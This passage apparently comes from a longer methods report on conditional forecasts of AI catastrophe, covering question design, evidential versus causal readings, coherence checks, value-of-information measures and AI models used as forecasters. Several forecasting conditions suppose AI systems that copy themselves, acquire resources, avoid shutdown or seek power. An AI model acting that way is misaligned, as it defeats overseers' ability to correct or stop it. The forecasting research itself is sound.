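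Likely events can't be very alarming, since P(C) × P(U|C) can't exceed P(U). An event with a 50% chance can at most double someone's estimate of the risk, and one with a 10% chance can at most multiply it by ten. The superforecasters gave AI a 43% chance of passing a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030, but a pass would multiply their estimates by only 1.1. They gave the accident with a million deaths a 6% chance, and it would multiply their estimates by 23. It had the highest score of any question, although that too depended on one person's strong opinion. The drawback of using an alarming event to test disagreement is that it probably won't happen, and most people will learn little from its absence. The researchers wonder whether they should have set the minimum probability higher than 10%, both because interviewees may fix on that number and because experts often consider dangerous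 events more likely than superforecasters do.

The choice of date matters more for the experts than for the superforecasters. The experts' average score was 0.63% for the 2030 questions and 5.9% for the later ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages were 1.2% and 1.5%. Asking only about the next few years therefore loses about nine-tenths of what the experts expected to learn, but questions about 2070 won't be resolved for decades.

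Question writers also choose between events and expert opinions. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system is aligned, so many of the questions rely on panels or named individuals. One would resolve as yes if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith were at least 90% confident that an advanced AI capable of strategic planning existed. Such conditions can cover things that no statistic measures, but a forecaster who doesn't trust the panel may ignore its verdict. The pathogen question depends entirely on a panel's opinion, yet it was the one that superforecasters most agreed was informative. The researchers think it may have done well because forecasters didn't have to guess whether anyone would want to use such a pathogen. The experts, however, ranked it twelfth of 13.

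The superforecasters generally preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. A question about whether aligned general AI would still be absent by 2070 scored 14.7% with the experts but 0.4% with the superforecasters, some of whom may have taken its absence as a sign that there would be no general AI at all. A list of conditions from only one side may therefore contain little that would change the other side's mind. Only three questions ranked in the top half for both groups: the two warning shots and a question that combined heavy spending on AI, expert agreement that alignment is hard, and political indifference.

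That last question also shows the problem with combining several things in one condition. Ten of the 25 questions about alignment combined different subjects, mostly with "and". Several weak signs can together make a strong one, but they are less likely to all happen than any one of them is to happen. If the answer is no, we also can't tell which part failed. Keeping the parts separate and arranging them in a tree solves this problem, but it requires many more forecasts.

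### The limits of the sample

The researchers hoped to interview people with every combination of views about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They recruited experts through their funders and contacts, and most of these experts expected advanced AI soon and considered it dangerous. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, so the skeptical view came mainly from superforecasters. When the two groups value different questions, we can't tell whether the cause is their views on AI, their professional training or their skill at forecasting.

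The comparison with popular questions also depends on the superforecasters alone. The experts rated only two of the ten platform questions. One of these, about whether a machine will match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.2% with them, higher than nine of the eleven interview questions they rated. Only four experts answered it, so this is weak evidence, but it is some reason to doubt that experts would have preferred the interview questions as strongly as the superforecasters did. No difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant in either group. The study is therefore better evidence that interviews can produce informative questions than that any particular question is the most informative.

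### Later uses and questions written by AI

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a series on Metaculus where anyone can forecast the outcome question and four of the conditions (the two warning shots, the revenue question and the accident with a million deaths). The series also has a conditional pair for each condition, in which forecasters estimate the risk of extinction if the condition comes true and if it doesn't.

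The same pairs appear in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, a market where people bet play money. In May 2026, its prices implied a 34% risk of extinction with a lockout and 8% without one. But the market had very few traders, and its prices are hard to reconcile. The overall risk must lie between the two figures in each pair, so it could be at most 13% given the pair for deep learning revenue (13% and 5%) and at least 13% given the pair for a power-seeking system (45% and 13%). Both pairs can be right only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and developers are certain never to shut down such a system.

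The main obstacle to wider use is the labor. The researchers suggest asking for fewer conditions in each interview and writing only one or two questions from it, or having language models do some of the work. Molly and Rajashree Agrawal held a small contest as an early trial at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote conditions for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the conditions by making forecasts. The judges also saw conditions written by a version of GPT-3.5 that the organizers had trained for the task. Without knowing which were which, the judges rated the model's conditions as more informative on average.

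AI systems can now write checkable questions in large numbers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to research, write and filter 1,499 forecasting questions and later look up the answers. The researchers estimate that about 4% were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. This could replace much of the work that the team of eight did, but a question with a clear answer can still be uninformative.

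*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested whether language models can write informative conditions. It had each of eight models write one condition per question for 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when the condition resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information. A moment picked at random would score 0.007 on average, and the most informative moment, picked with hindsight, would score 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models may do better.

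Small differences in a condition's wording had large effects on its score. For a question about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, Claude's condition was that French police would identify or arrest a suspect. Another model's condition was that they would arrest and charge one. The market moved sharply when police arrested two suspects, and Claude's condition scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already absorbed the news, and the stricter condition scored 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues also noticed that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring conditions concerned announcements or statements of intent. These coincided with price movements but improved other models' forecasts less than the conditions from the two best models. That is a reason to prefer conditions about actions to conditions about statements.

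There is also some evidence that a model is a poor judge of what its own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their forecasts of an event would disagree about. They then had the models forecast each event many times and compared the reasoning, using 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus. The predictions matched the real points of disagreement less often than they would have if the two lists had been paired at random. For instance, before forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model expected the airline's cash reserves to matter, but one of the points on which its forecasts actually differed was a standard bankruptcy-risk score.

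Reber and colleagues conclude that it is better to collect many forecasts and look for the facts on which the forecasts differ. Some of the facts they found were about the past, such as how many turnovers a basketball team had forced in an earlier game. Such a fact can explain why two forecasts differ, but it can't be a condition in a tree because anyone can already look it up.

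## Asking for the conditional forecasts

After choosing a condition, researchers have to ask people what they would think if it happened. In the 2023 study, participants estimated how likely each condition was, then gave their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 "conditional on this question resolving positively". People can understand that phrase in many ways, and these differences can create a disagreement or hide one.

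### Effects and evidence

Suppose the condition is that the US government passes a law regulating AI. On a causal reading, a forecaster considers how the law would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. On an evidential reading, a forecaster treats the law as a clue about what else had happened by then, and estimates the risk in a world where it passed. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two readings can lead to opposite answers. The law might lower the risk, but Congress might pass it only because AI had become alarming. Someone could therefore favor the law and still worry more on hearing that it had passed.

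The table shows one forecaster's beliefs, using invented numbers. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will become alarming, and that the law has an 80% chance of passing if it does and a 10% chance otherwise. In both cases, the forecaster expects the law to cut the risk of catastrophe by a third.

| Future | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming AI, law passes | 24% | 20% |
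| Alarming AI, no law | 6% | 30% |
| No alarming AI, law passes | 7% | 2% |
| No alarming AI, no law | 63% | 3% |

On the evidential reading, the risk is 15.9% if the law passes and 5.3% if it doesn't, because the law passes mostly in futures where AI is alarming. On the causal reading, the chance of alarming AI stays at 30% whether or not the law passes, so the risk is 7.4% with the law and 11.1% without it. We could therefore report, from the same beliefs, that the law triples the risk or that it cuts the risk by a third.

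A test of disagreement needs the evidential reading, because only the evidential figures are guaranteed to satisfy the rule of total probability. Weighted by the 31% chance that the law passes and the 69% chance that it doesn't, they average to 8.6%, which is the forecaster's overall estimate. The causal figures average to 10%. If two people both held the beliefs in the table, but one answered causally and the other evidentially, they would seem to disagree by 8.5 points about a world with the law.

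Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants used the evidential reading, judging by what the participants wrote. Flint, a skeptic, couldn't see how very fast economic growth would lead to extinction, but supposed it might indicate that AI had gained a lot of influence without adequate controls. The clearest case is the condition that the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, when asked again in 2030, would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Given that condition, the median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, up from 0.1%. A survey result can't do much to cause a catastrophe, so the skeptics were presumably imagining what might have changed the superforecasters' minds.

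This makes the answers about policy hard to use. One condition was that the US government adopted at least five of twelve proposals by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. All 11 concerned participants would lower their estimates if it did, and the group's median would be 18% with the policies and 28% without them. We can't tell how much of that difference they credited to the policies themselves and how much to having a government that took the risk seriously.

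Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) imagines a 2025 market on whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. Traders might say yes because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and then continue into the next year. That doesn't mean voting for Democrats would harm the economy. A market can only pay out on what people observe, and nobody will observe how the same economy would have done if the other party had won.

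Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that one way to avoid this problem is to ask about other relevant factors too and compare futures that differ only in who won. In the table, comparing the first row with the second and the third with the fourth shows that the law lowers the risk each time. But ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a person to forecast.

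It is easier to make the intended reading explicit. For the evidential reading, we could tell forecasters to imagine learning in 2031 that the law had passed, and nothing else about the years in between. For the causal one, we could tell them to imagine that a coin toss had decided whether it passed.

### Different events under one wording

Even people who read the question the same way may be thinking of different events. Alex Lawsen gives the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk would be 30% after a serious struggle and 1% after an incident that only technically counts as resistance. If one thinks 80% of the cases that count would be serious and the other thinks 5% would be, their conditional forecasts will be 24.2% and 2.5%.

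In the 2023 study, this happened with the question of whether testers would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ash, a skeptic, could imagine the criteria being met "in an underwhelming way", and Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically met them. Blake said the chance of a model doing these things unprompted in the real world was far lower than the 15% he gave for the question as written. Kim, another skeptic, would raise the estimated risk from 0.02% to 5% after such a finding, but said this depended on whether the result was real or the model had only passed some researchers' toy threshold.

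Ume, a concerned participant, would lower the risk from 60% to 3%. Ume doubted that people would test a dangerous system in a sufficiently open environment. If testers did report these abilities, Ume thought the system most likely shared human goals and was willingly showing what it could do. Kim, a skeptic, was thinking of an AI virus that nobody could track down. So after the same announcement, Kim would be more worried than Ume.

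Better wording could settle whether an underwhelming result counts, but Ume and Kim would still disagree about which kinds of systems people will test. To find such disagreements, we can ask each forecaster, before they give a number, to describe the most likely way for the condition to come true. We can then turn those descriptions into separate questions for everyone.

Sometimes a question is worded too vaguely for any forecast to be useful. When the researchers asked about AI systems showing that different goals lead them to seek the same things, Wesley, a member of the concerned group, said the answer depended so much on who was judging that it was "essentially meaningless".

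### Asking about one branch or both

The researchers asked for the risk if the condition happened, but not for the risk if it didn't. They calculated the second figure from the other three by rearranging the rule of total probability:

P(U|not-C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / P(not-C)

Ume put the overall risk at 60%, the chance of the testers' finding at 6%, and the risk given that finding at 3%. The formula gives 63.6% for the risk without such a finding. Calculating this figure saves time and guarantees that the answers fit together, but any inconsistency in a person's answers then ends up entirely in a number they never gave.

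The problem is worst when the condition is likely. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20% and the chance of the condition being met at 80%. If they say the risk would be 22% if the condition is met, the formula gives a risk of 12% if it isn't. If they say 24%, the formula gives 4%, and if they say 26%, it gives −4%, which is impossible. Few people can tell a 22% risk from a 24% risk of something that has never happened. If the condition had a 5% chance of being met, the same change from 22% to 24% would lower the calculated figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

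The calculation also assumes that the person's overall estimate and conditional forecast reflect the same views. During the eight-week study, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their overall estimates. In a long project, it is safer to ask for the overall estimate again with each conditional forecast.

Researchers can instead ask about both branches, as the forecasting platform Metaculus does. Its users click "IF YES" and "IF NO" and enter a forecast for each. This also works for dates and quantities, such as when people will reach Mars if SpaceX gets to orbit and if it doesn't. Researchers who also ask for P(C) and P(U) have four answers, one more than they need, so they can check whether the answers are consistent.

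That check can catch a causal reading. A forecaster who held the beliefs in the table about regulation and read the question causally would give 7.4% with the law and 11.1% without it. The weighted average of those is 10%, which doesn't match their overall estimate of 8.6%. If we asked only for the forecast with the law and calculated the other from the overall estimate, we would get 9.2%, which looks reasonable but is wrong on either reading. Carelessness could also cause a mismatch, so finding one is a reason to ask forecasters what they meant.

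### Checking for coherence

With only three answers, the main thing to check is whether they are consistent with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for sets of answers in which P(C) × P(U|C) was larger than P(U), asked participants to revise them, and dropped the ones that participants wouldn't or couldn't fix.

After participants had a chance to revise their answers, the researchers dropped 13 of 647 sets, or 2%. Six were still impossible. In the other seven, the calculated risk without the condition was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible, but the researchers took it to be a mistake. Four of the 13 came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds. The 2% doesn't include incoherent first answers that participants corrected.

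The check is also much stricter for skeptics. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.1% and the condition at 5% fails by giving any conditional risk above 2%. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25% and the condition at 20% can't fail, because even a conditional risk of 100% would account for only 20 of the 25 points. The concerned group's median initial estimate of the risk was 25%, and its median forecast for 24 of the 37 conditions was no higher than that. A participant with those median answers would have passed on all 24 conditions whatever conditional risk they gave. So the low failure rate is some evidence that the skeptics were careful, but little evidence that the concerned group was.

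The check also doesn't compare a person's answers to different questions. Yael, who said the finding about dangerous abilities was probably a bad sign, admitted to being "really confused" and to giving an answer that partly conflicted with an earlier one. To catch such conflicts, researchers can include pairs of conditions where one implies the other, since nobody should think the more demanding condition is more likely.

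### Ten minutes or an hour

The researchers suggested spending about ten minutes on most questions, but asked for about an hour on four. Three of those four also had a quick version.

| Condition and group | Chance of condition, quick | Chance of condition, long | Risk if it happens, quick | Risk if it happens, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots, concerned | 9% | 5% | 37% | 17% |
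| Escalating warning shots, skeptics | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| Dangerous abilities, concerned | 40% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Dangerous abilities, skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Muehlhauser's policies, concerned | 65% | 36% | 20% | 18% |
| Muehlhauser's policies, skeptics | 15% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

"Escalating warning shots" means two AI disasters by 2030. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, must kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. In the quick version, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk after two such disasters was 37%, up from the 25% they started with. In the long version it was 17%, so the same events now lowered their estimate.

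An hour might have given people time to consider how governments would respond to the first disaster, but the researchers had also clarified the wording of the long version. They explained that AI drones in the war in Ukraine and falls in a company's market value wouldn't count, whereas a terrorist attack using a much deadlier bioweapon made possible by AI would. Only eight concerned participants answered the quick version, of whom six would have raised their estimates and two would have lowered them. Only seven answered the long version, and three would have raised their estimates while four lowered them. If one of those four had raised theirs instead, most of the group would again have treated the disasters as bad news. Individual answers to the long version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median doesn't describe the group's views well.

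The skeptics' estimates after two disasters and after a finding of dangerous abilities each rose about fourfold between versions. People who see little risk may need more than ten minutes to imagine being wrong. If so, quick surveys will make skeptics look less responsive to evidence than they are. Two questions with different respondents in each version can't establish this, but it would be easy to test by giving the same people the same wording twice.

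The answers about policy changed even more. The quick version required the government to adopt four of Muehlhauser's proposals and the long version required five, so the long version should have seemed less likely, apart from its slightly later deadline. Yet the skeptics' median rose from 15% to 50%, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%, so the skeptics now expected more regulation than the concerned group did. Again, this may be partly because different people answered, and governments were starting to respond to AI that spring. But if the two groups' disagreement had been divided into a forecast part and a conditional part, the forecast part would have changed sign between versions.

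### Rewards and accuracy

Forecasters usually have a reason to be careful, because someone will eventually score them. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This still works for a conditional forecast if we cancel the question when the condition fails. The forecast then affects the score only if the condition happens, so the best answer is still the forecaster's honest estimate for that case.

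The drawback of these conditional forecasts is that they will probably never be scored, because a forecast counts only if its condition is met. The median skeptic gave escalating warning shots a 0.25% chance in the long version, so a skeptic could expect a forecast with that condition to count about one time in 400. Markets have to return traders' money when a condition isn't met, and Alexander gives this as one reason they have been slow to offer such questions. It helps to ask for a second forecast that assumes the condition isn't met, because one of the two will always count. For an alarming condition, though, that will usually be the second forecast, which is less interesting.

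Forecasts of extinction are harder to score, because if it happens, nobody will be left to calculate a score or collect a prize. Forecasters can only be scored if humanity survives, and in that case the best forecast was 0%. Paying people for accuracy about extinction would therefore reward them for denying the risk, whatever they believed. The 2023 study avoided this by paying participants by the hour, but that gave them no financial reason to be accurate. Researchers can score forecasts of the conditions themselves, most of which resolve by 2030. They could also extend the tournament's reciprocal scoring by asking people to predict one another's conditional forecasts, though that rewards knowledge of what others think.

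Rosenberg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence on whether people are accurate when they make conditional forecasts of this kind. Most research on forecasting covers ordinary questions about geopolitics that resolve within two years. They cite work by Tetlock and colleagues in which experts forecasting over 25 years beat simple extrapolation on some types of question but were much less accurate than over short periods. These results don't show how well people can estimate the risk in a world they don't expect to see.

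The obvious way to test the accuracy of conditional forecasts is to ask many questions that resolve soon, but when the conditions are unlikely, few of the questions will test what people said would follow from them. If each condition has a 10% chance of happening, a hundred questions will provide about ten such tests, and about ninety of what people said would follow if the condition didn't happen. Researchers can also check whether people change their minds as they said they would, but this measures self-knowledge more than accuracy.

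### Asking AI models

AI models can answer far more of these questions than people can, and they don't get tired. They are also good forecasters now. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's test, ForecastBench.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which leading AI models forecast catastrophes. At its launch in September, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the forecasts run weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

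The outcome question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, a much lower bar than extinction. On September 10, the median of the four models' forecasts was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. In May and June, experts on one of the institute's panels had given lower forecasts on a similar question, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models also disagreed with each other, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

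The conditional forecasts are about how fast AI improves. Each model predicts the top score six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. It then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower than its median prediction. In September, the median prediction for March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the overall figure of 0.47% would give about 0.67%.

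This is a large effect for six months of moderately fast progress. If it were typical of all above-median scores, below-median scores would have to multiply the risk by about 0.58, since the two halves are equally likely. Each model used its own 75th percentile, so the four may have assumed different scores. We can still measure how sensitive each model's estimate is to progress, but to find out why Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are so far apart, we would have to give them both the same score.

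AI models may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the institute tested this about a year before his November 2026 article, and that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought current models were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. A benchmark that should give a better answer was due within a few months.

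AIRO's condition also concerns AI progress, which forecasters find unusually hard to predict. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. A conditional forecast should partly avoid this weakness, because the model only has to predict what would follow from a given score. But if a model underestimates progress, its 75th percentile will also be too low, and what it treats as fast progress may be closer to what actually happens.

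The institute is also using a strategy game called Freeciv to study whether AI can distinguish what an event would cause from what it would only be evidence for. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times to measure what the change causes. They can compare a model's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the results. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but Alexander argues that the differences between a model's skill at the three kinds of forecast might be similar in both.

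Those differences would matter if governments acted on the forecasts. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasters access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster if a lab deployed its system, and regulators would use the estimates to decide when to intervene. If labs tend to deploy only the systems that pass their safety tests, deployment is a sign of safety, and a forecaster using the evidential reading would give a low estimate. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular system needs an estimate based on the causal reading.

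## Measuring how far each answer would move people

Conditional forecasts are hard to compare by eye. One person may think an event is likely but would barely change their estimate, while another may think it is very unlikely but would find it alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute's two measures, value of information (VOI) for one person and value of discrimination (VOD) for a pair, combine the size of the change with the event's probability. Both use logarithms, which affects who appears open to persuasion.

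### Value of information

The calculation starts from the logarithmic score, another way of grading forecasts. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero. In base 10, someone who gave an event a 20% chance scores −0.70 if it happens. If it doesn't, they score −0.10, because they gave that result an 80% chance.

Suppose someone learns whether C happened and revises their estimate of U accordingly. Their VOI is the improvement in score they expect from doing so:

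VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not-C) × D[P(U|not-C), P(U)]

D stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability estimates are. For a new estimate p and an old estimate q, it is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

D is how much score a person would lose, on average, by keeping the old estimate if the new one is right. It is zero if the estimate doesn't change and positive if it moves in either direction. For small changes, D grows roughly with the square of the change, so one shift of two points counts about twice as much as two shifts of one point.

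Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. This person thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put the risk at 28% if it did. That implies a risk of 15.7% if it didn't. The divergence is 0.00797 for the rise to 28% and 0.00267 for the fall to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045.

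That number means little until it is compared with the most this person could gain, which would come from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. At present, they expect a score of 0.2 × (−0.699) + 0.8 × (−0.097), or −0.217. If they knew the answer, they would score zero, a gain of 0.217. The condition's VOI is 2.08% of that. McCaslin and colleagues explain that this maximum is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty, so the percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the condition to remove.

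A condition that could move someone to either 28% or 15.7% removes only 2% of their uncertainty, because after either answer they would still be very unsure whether the catastrophe will happen. To remove about 5%, a condition with a 20% chance of happening would have to move someone from 25% to about 6% if it happened, and to almost 30% if it didn't. For someone who starts at 1%, a condition with the same chance would remove about 9.5% by moving them to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't.

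The base of the logarithm changes the VOI but not the percentage. Dai and colleagues used base 2, which gives an answer in bits. The 0.0045 in the example is 0.015 bits, close to the 0.016 that the best model's conditions averaged in their test. But they measured how far market prices actually moved, whereas VOI measures how far a person expects to move.

### Red flags

VOI is sometimes the wrong measure because it gives little weight to an event that someone considers almost impossible, however alarming it would be. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would greatly increase someone's estimate of the risk and a "green flag" if it would greatly reduce it, regardless of how likely the event is.

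The table compares how five participants in the 2023 study answered the question of whether testers would find dangerous abilities in leading AI models. The last two columns apply the formula to their answers.

| Participant | Risk now | Chance of finding | Risk after finding | VOI | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ume, concerned | 60% | 6% | 3% | 0.021 | 7.2% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 0.0032 | 1.4% |
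| Gus, skeptic | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 0.0012 | 8.8% |
| Blake, skeptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.00000075 | 0.01% |
| Kim, skeptic | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.0001 | 12% |

The finding is a red flag for Kim, whose estimate would rise 250-fold, and a green flag for Ume, whose estimate would fall 20-fold. VOI ignores the direction of the change, so a high score means only that the answer matters to someone.

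The finding would raise Gus's estimate only tenfold, compared with 250-fold for Kim, but Gus's VOI is about twelve times Kim's, mainly because Gus thinks the finding is 35 times as likely. Kim's VOI is a higher percentage of its maximum because Kim is already so sure that there is little left to learn. If Kim had given the finding a one-in-a-million chance, it would still raise Kim's estimate 250-fold, but both the VOI and the percentage would be about a thousand times smaller.

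The right measure depends on its purpose. A government deciding which events should trigger an emergency review needs red flags, since it only has to act if one of them happens. A research group deciding which questions to forecast over the next year needs VOI, or it may spend that time on events that almost certainly won't happen. In conversation, people often ask what event would change someone's mind without asking how likely that event is, which will tend to produce red flags.

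The percentages let us compare someone at 0.1%, who can gain at most 0.0034, with someone at 25%, who can gain up to 0.24. But a very confident person can have a high percentage even if they expect to learn very little. Kim's 12% is the highest in the table, although Yael expects to learn about 30 times as much in absolute terms.

We also have to calculate VOI for each person before taking a group's median. In the long version of the question about two escalating AI disasters, the skeptics' median answers were 0.1% for the overall risk, 0.25% for the chance of the disasters and 1.3% for the risk after them. If one person had given all three answers, the condition would be worth about 0.7% of their maximum, but the median of the skeptics' actual percentages was 0.01%. The three medians can come from different people, and there may be nobody in the group who holds all three views.

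### How far people can expect to move

Someone's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. For a single condition, this is the rule of total probability, but it also applies to everything a person might learn over the coming years.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever putting it at 1%. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, someone who puts the risk at one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that raises their estimate to 0.1%. Skeptics' expected movements are bound to be small in percentage points, so small movements don't show that skeptics are ignoring evidence.

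The limit can also show skeptics that their estimates are too low. In an essay from May 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies it to people who dismiss the risk from AI. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore be at least 90% confident that they will never put it at 10%. Carlsmith doubts that many people are that confident. He had watched people become much more worried each time they tried a new model, though they could have predicted that the models would improve. He had noticed the same thing in himself. The latest language models surprised him when he used them, although his explicit beliefs had given him little reason to be surprised.

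One skeptic in the 2023 study discovered the problem independently. This participant started with a forecast of 0.000001%. During a call, the participant wondered aloud how likely events in the next seven years were to change that figure, and guessed maybe 50%, with any change almost certainly upward. It then occurred to the participant that "maybe that means my forecast is too low." The participant raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again.

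The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't determine the new number. If the participant expected a 50% chance of a tenfold rise and otherwise no change, the average would be 5.5 times the original estimate. To keep the original estimate, the participant would have to expect it to fall if nothing alarming happened.

People can sometimes consistently think that their estimate of a risk will probably rise. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that general AI will arrive by 2040, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does and none if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 4%. They should think there is an 80% chance that their estimate will be 5% in 2040 and a 20% chance that it will be zero, which averages to 4%. Carlsmith makes this point about risks that depend on something likely but not certain. A person can predict that they will become more worried before they find out whether they are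 safe, but the predictable part of the increase has to be small.

This matters when someone's estimate has been rising slowly for years. A steady rise doesn't by itself show that they have been reasoning badly. The person in the example would probably see their estimate rise from 4% to 5% in small steps as general AI came closer. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a common response to people whose estimates keep rising, which is that they should notice the trend and jump straight to where it is heading. That criticism would be fair if the person had gone from 0.1% to 10% because of developments they had expected all along.

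### Points, odds and divergence

Suppose the testers announce that AI models have these dangerous abilities. If we treat the skeptics' medians as one person's answers, that person would go from 0.1% to 1%. Yael would go from 22.9% to 30.5%. Whose mind has changed more depends on whether we measure the change as a ratio or in percentage points.

| Scale | Median skeptic | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.9 | 7.6 |
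| Change in odds | × 10 | × 1.5 |
| Divergence | 0.0061 | 0.0066 |

In percentage points, Yael moves more than eight times as far, and the skeptic looks stubborn. In odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, the skeptic moves tenfold and Yael hardly moves. By the divergence used in VOI, they move almost equally far. (These figures leave out how likely each person considers the announcement, which would favor Yael in a VOI calculation.)

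Dai and colleagues cite a survey in which Nelson sorts measures of a question's usefulness into similar families. Some use likelihood ratios, some the information a person expects to gain, and some the absolute change in belief. Their results differ because they measure different things.

The change in a person's odds measures how strong they think the evidence is. By Bayes' rule, the factor by which their odds change equals how many times as likely they think the event is in futures that end in catastrophe as in futures that don't. The skeptic therefore thinks the announcement is about ten times as likely if humanity is heading for catastrophe. Yael thinks it is only about one and a half times as likely, which makes it rather weak evidence. Of the three scales, this is the best for judging whether someone would take an event seriously as evidence.

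Percentage points matter more for many decisions. If the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, Yael's change of 7.6 points justifies about eight times as much extra spending as the skeptic's change of 0.9 points. Even after a tenfold increase, a tiny risk may still be too small to affect anyone's decisions.

The odds scale also gives a lot of weight to some differences that the forecasters considered arbitrary. The participant who twice raised an estimate tenfold admitted to making the second change with "very little in the way of logic", after a long private argument about how many zeros to use. Another had mistakenly typed one in ten million instead of one in a million. A third worked through a series of questions and arrived at about a hundredth of their official forecast, which they had kept higher partly because they disliked forecasts near zero. A tenfold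 change in odds would take Yael from 22.9% to about 75%, and nobody would make that change because of a typo or a dislike of small numbers. The odds scale is therefore less trustworthy when estimates are far below 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of their participants gave low estimates, and they think that going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. A VOI based on the Brier score would square the changes, so the second would count 900 times as much as the first. With the divergence, the second still counts nearly nine times as much. The smaller change counts for more, by a factor of about six, only when we divide by each person's maximum. The percentages therefore fit the researchers' intuition better than the VOI itself does.

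### Value of discrimination

VOD uses the same divergence to compare two people. Call their estimates a and b. Their disagreement is the sum of the divergences in both directions:

Disagreement = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

One term is what the second person would gain in score by adopting the first person's estimate if the first person is right. The other is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's estimate if the second is right. The measure includes both because we don't know who is right. VOD is then

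VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not-C]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's forecasts of C. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds, which is the square root of their product. Blake gave the testers' finding a 15% chance, or odds of 0.176, and Yael gave it 31.5%, or odds of 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which converts back to a probability of 22.17%.

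| | Now | If finding | If no finding | Expected afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
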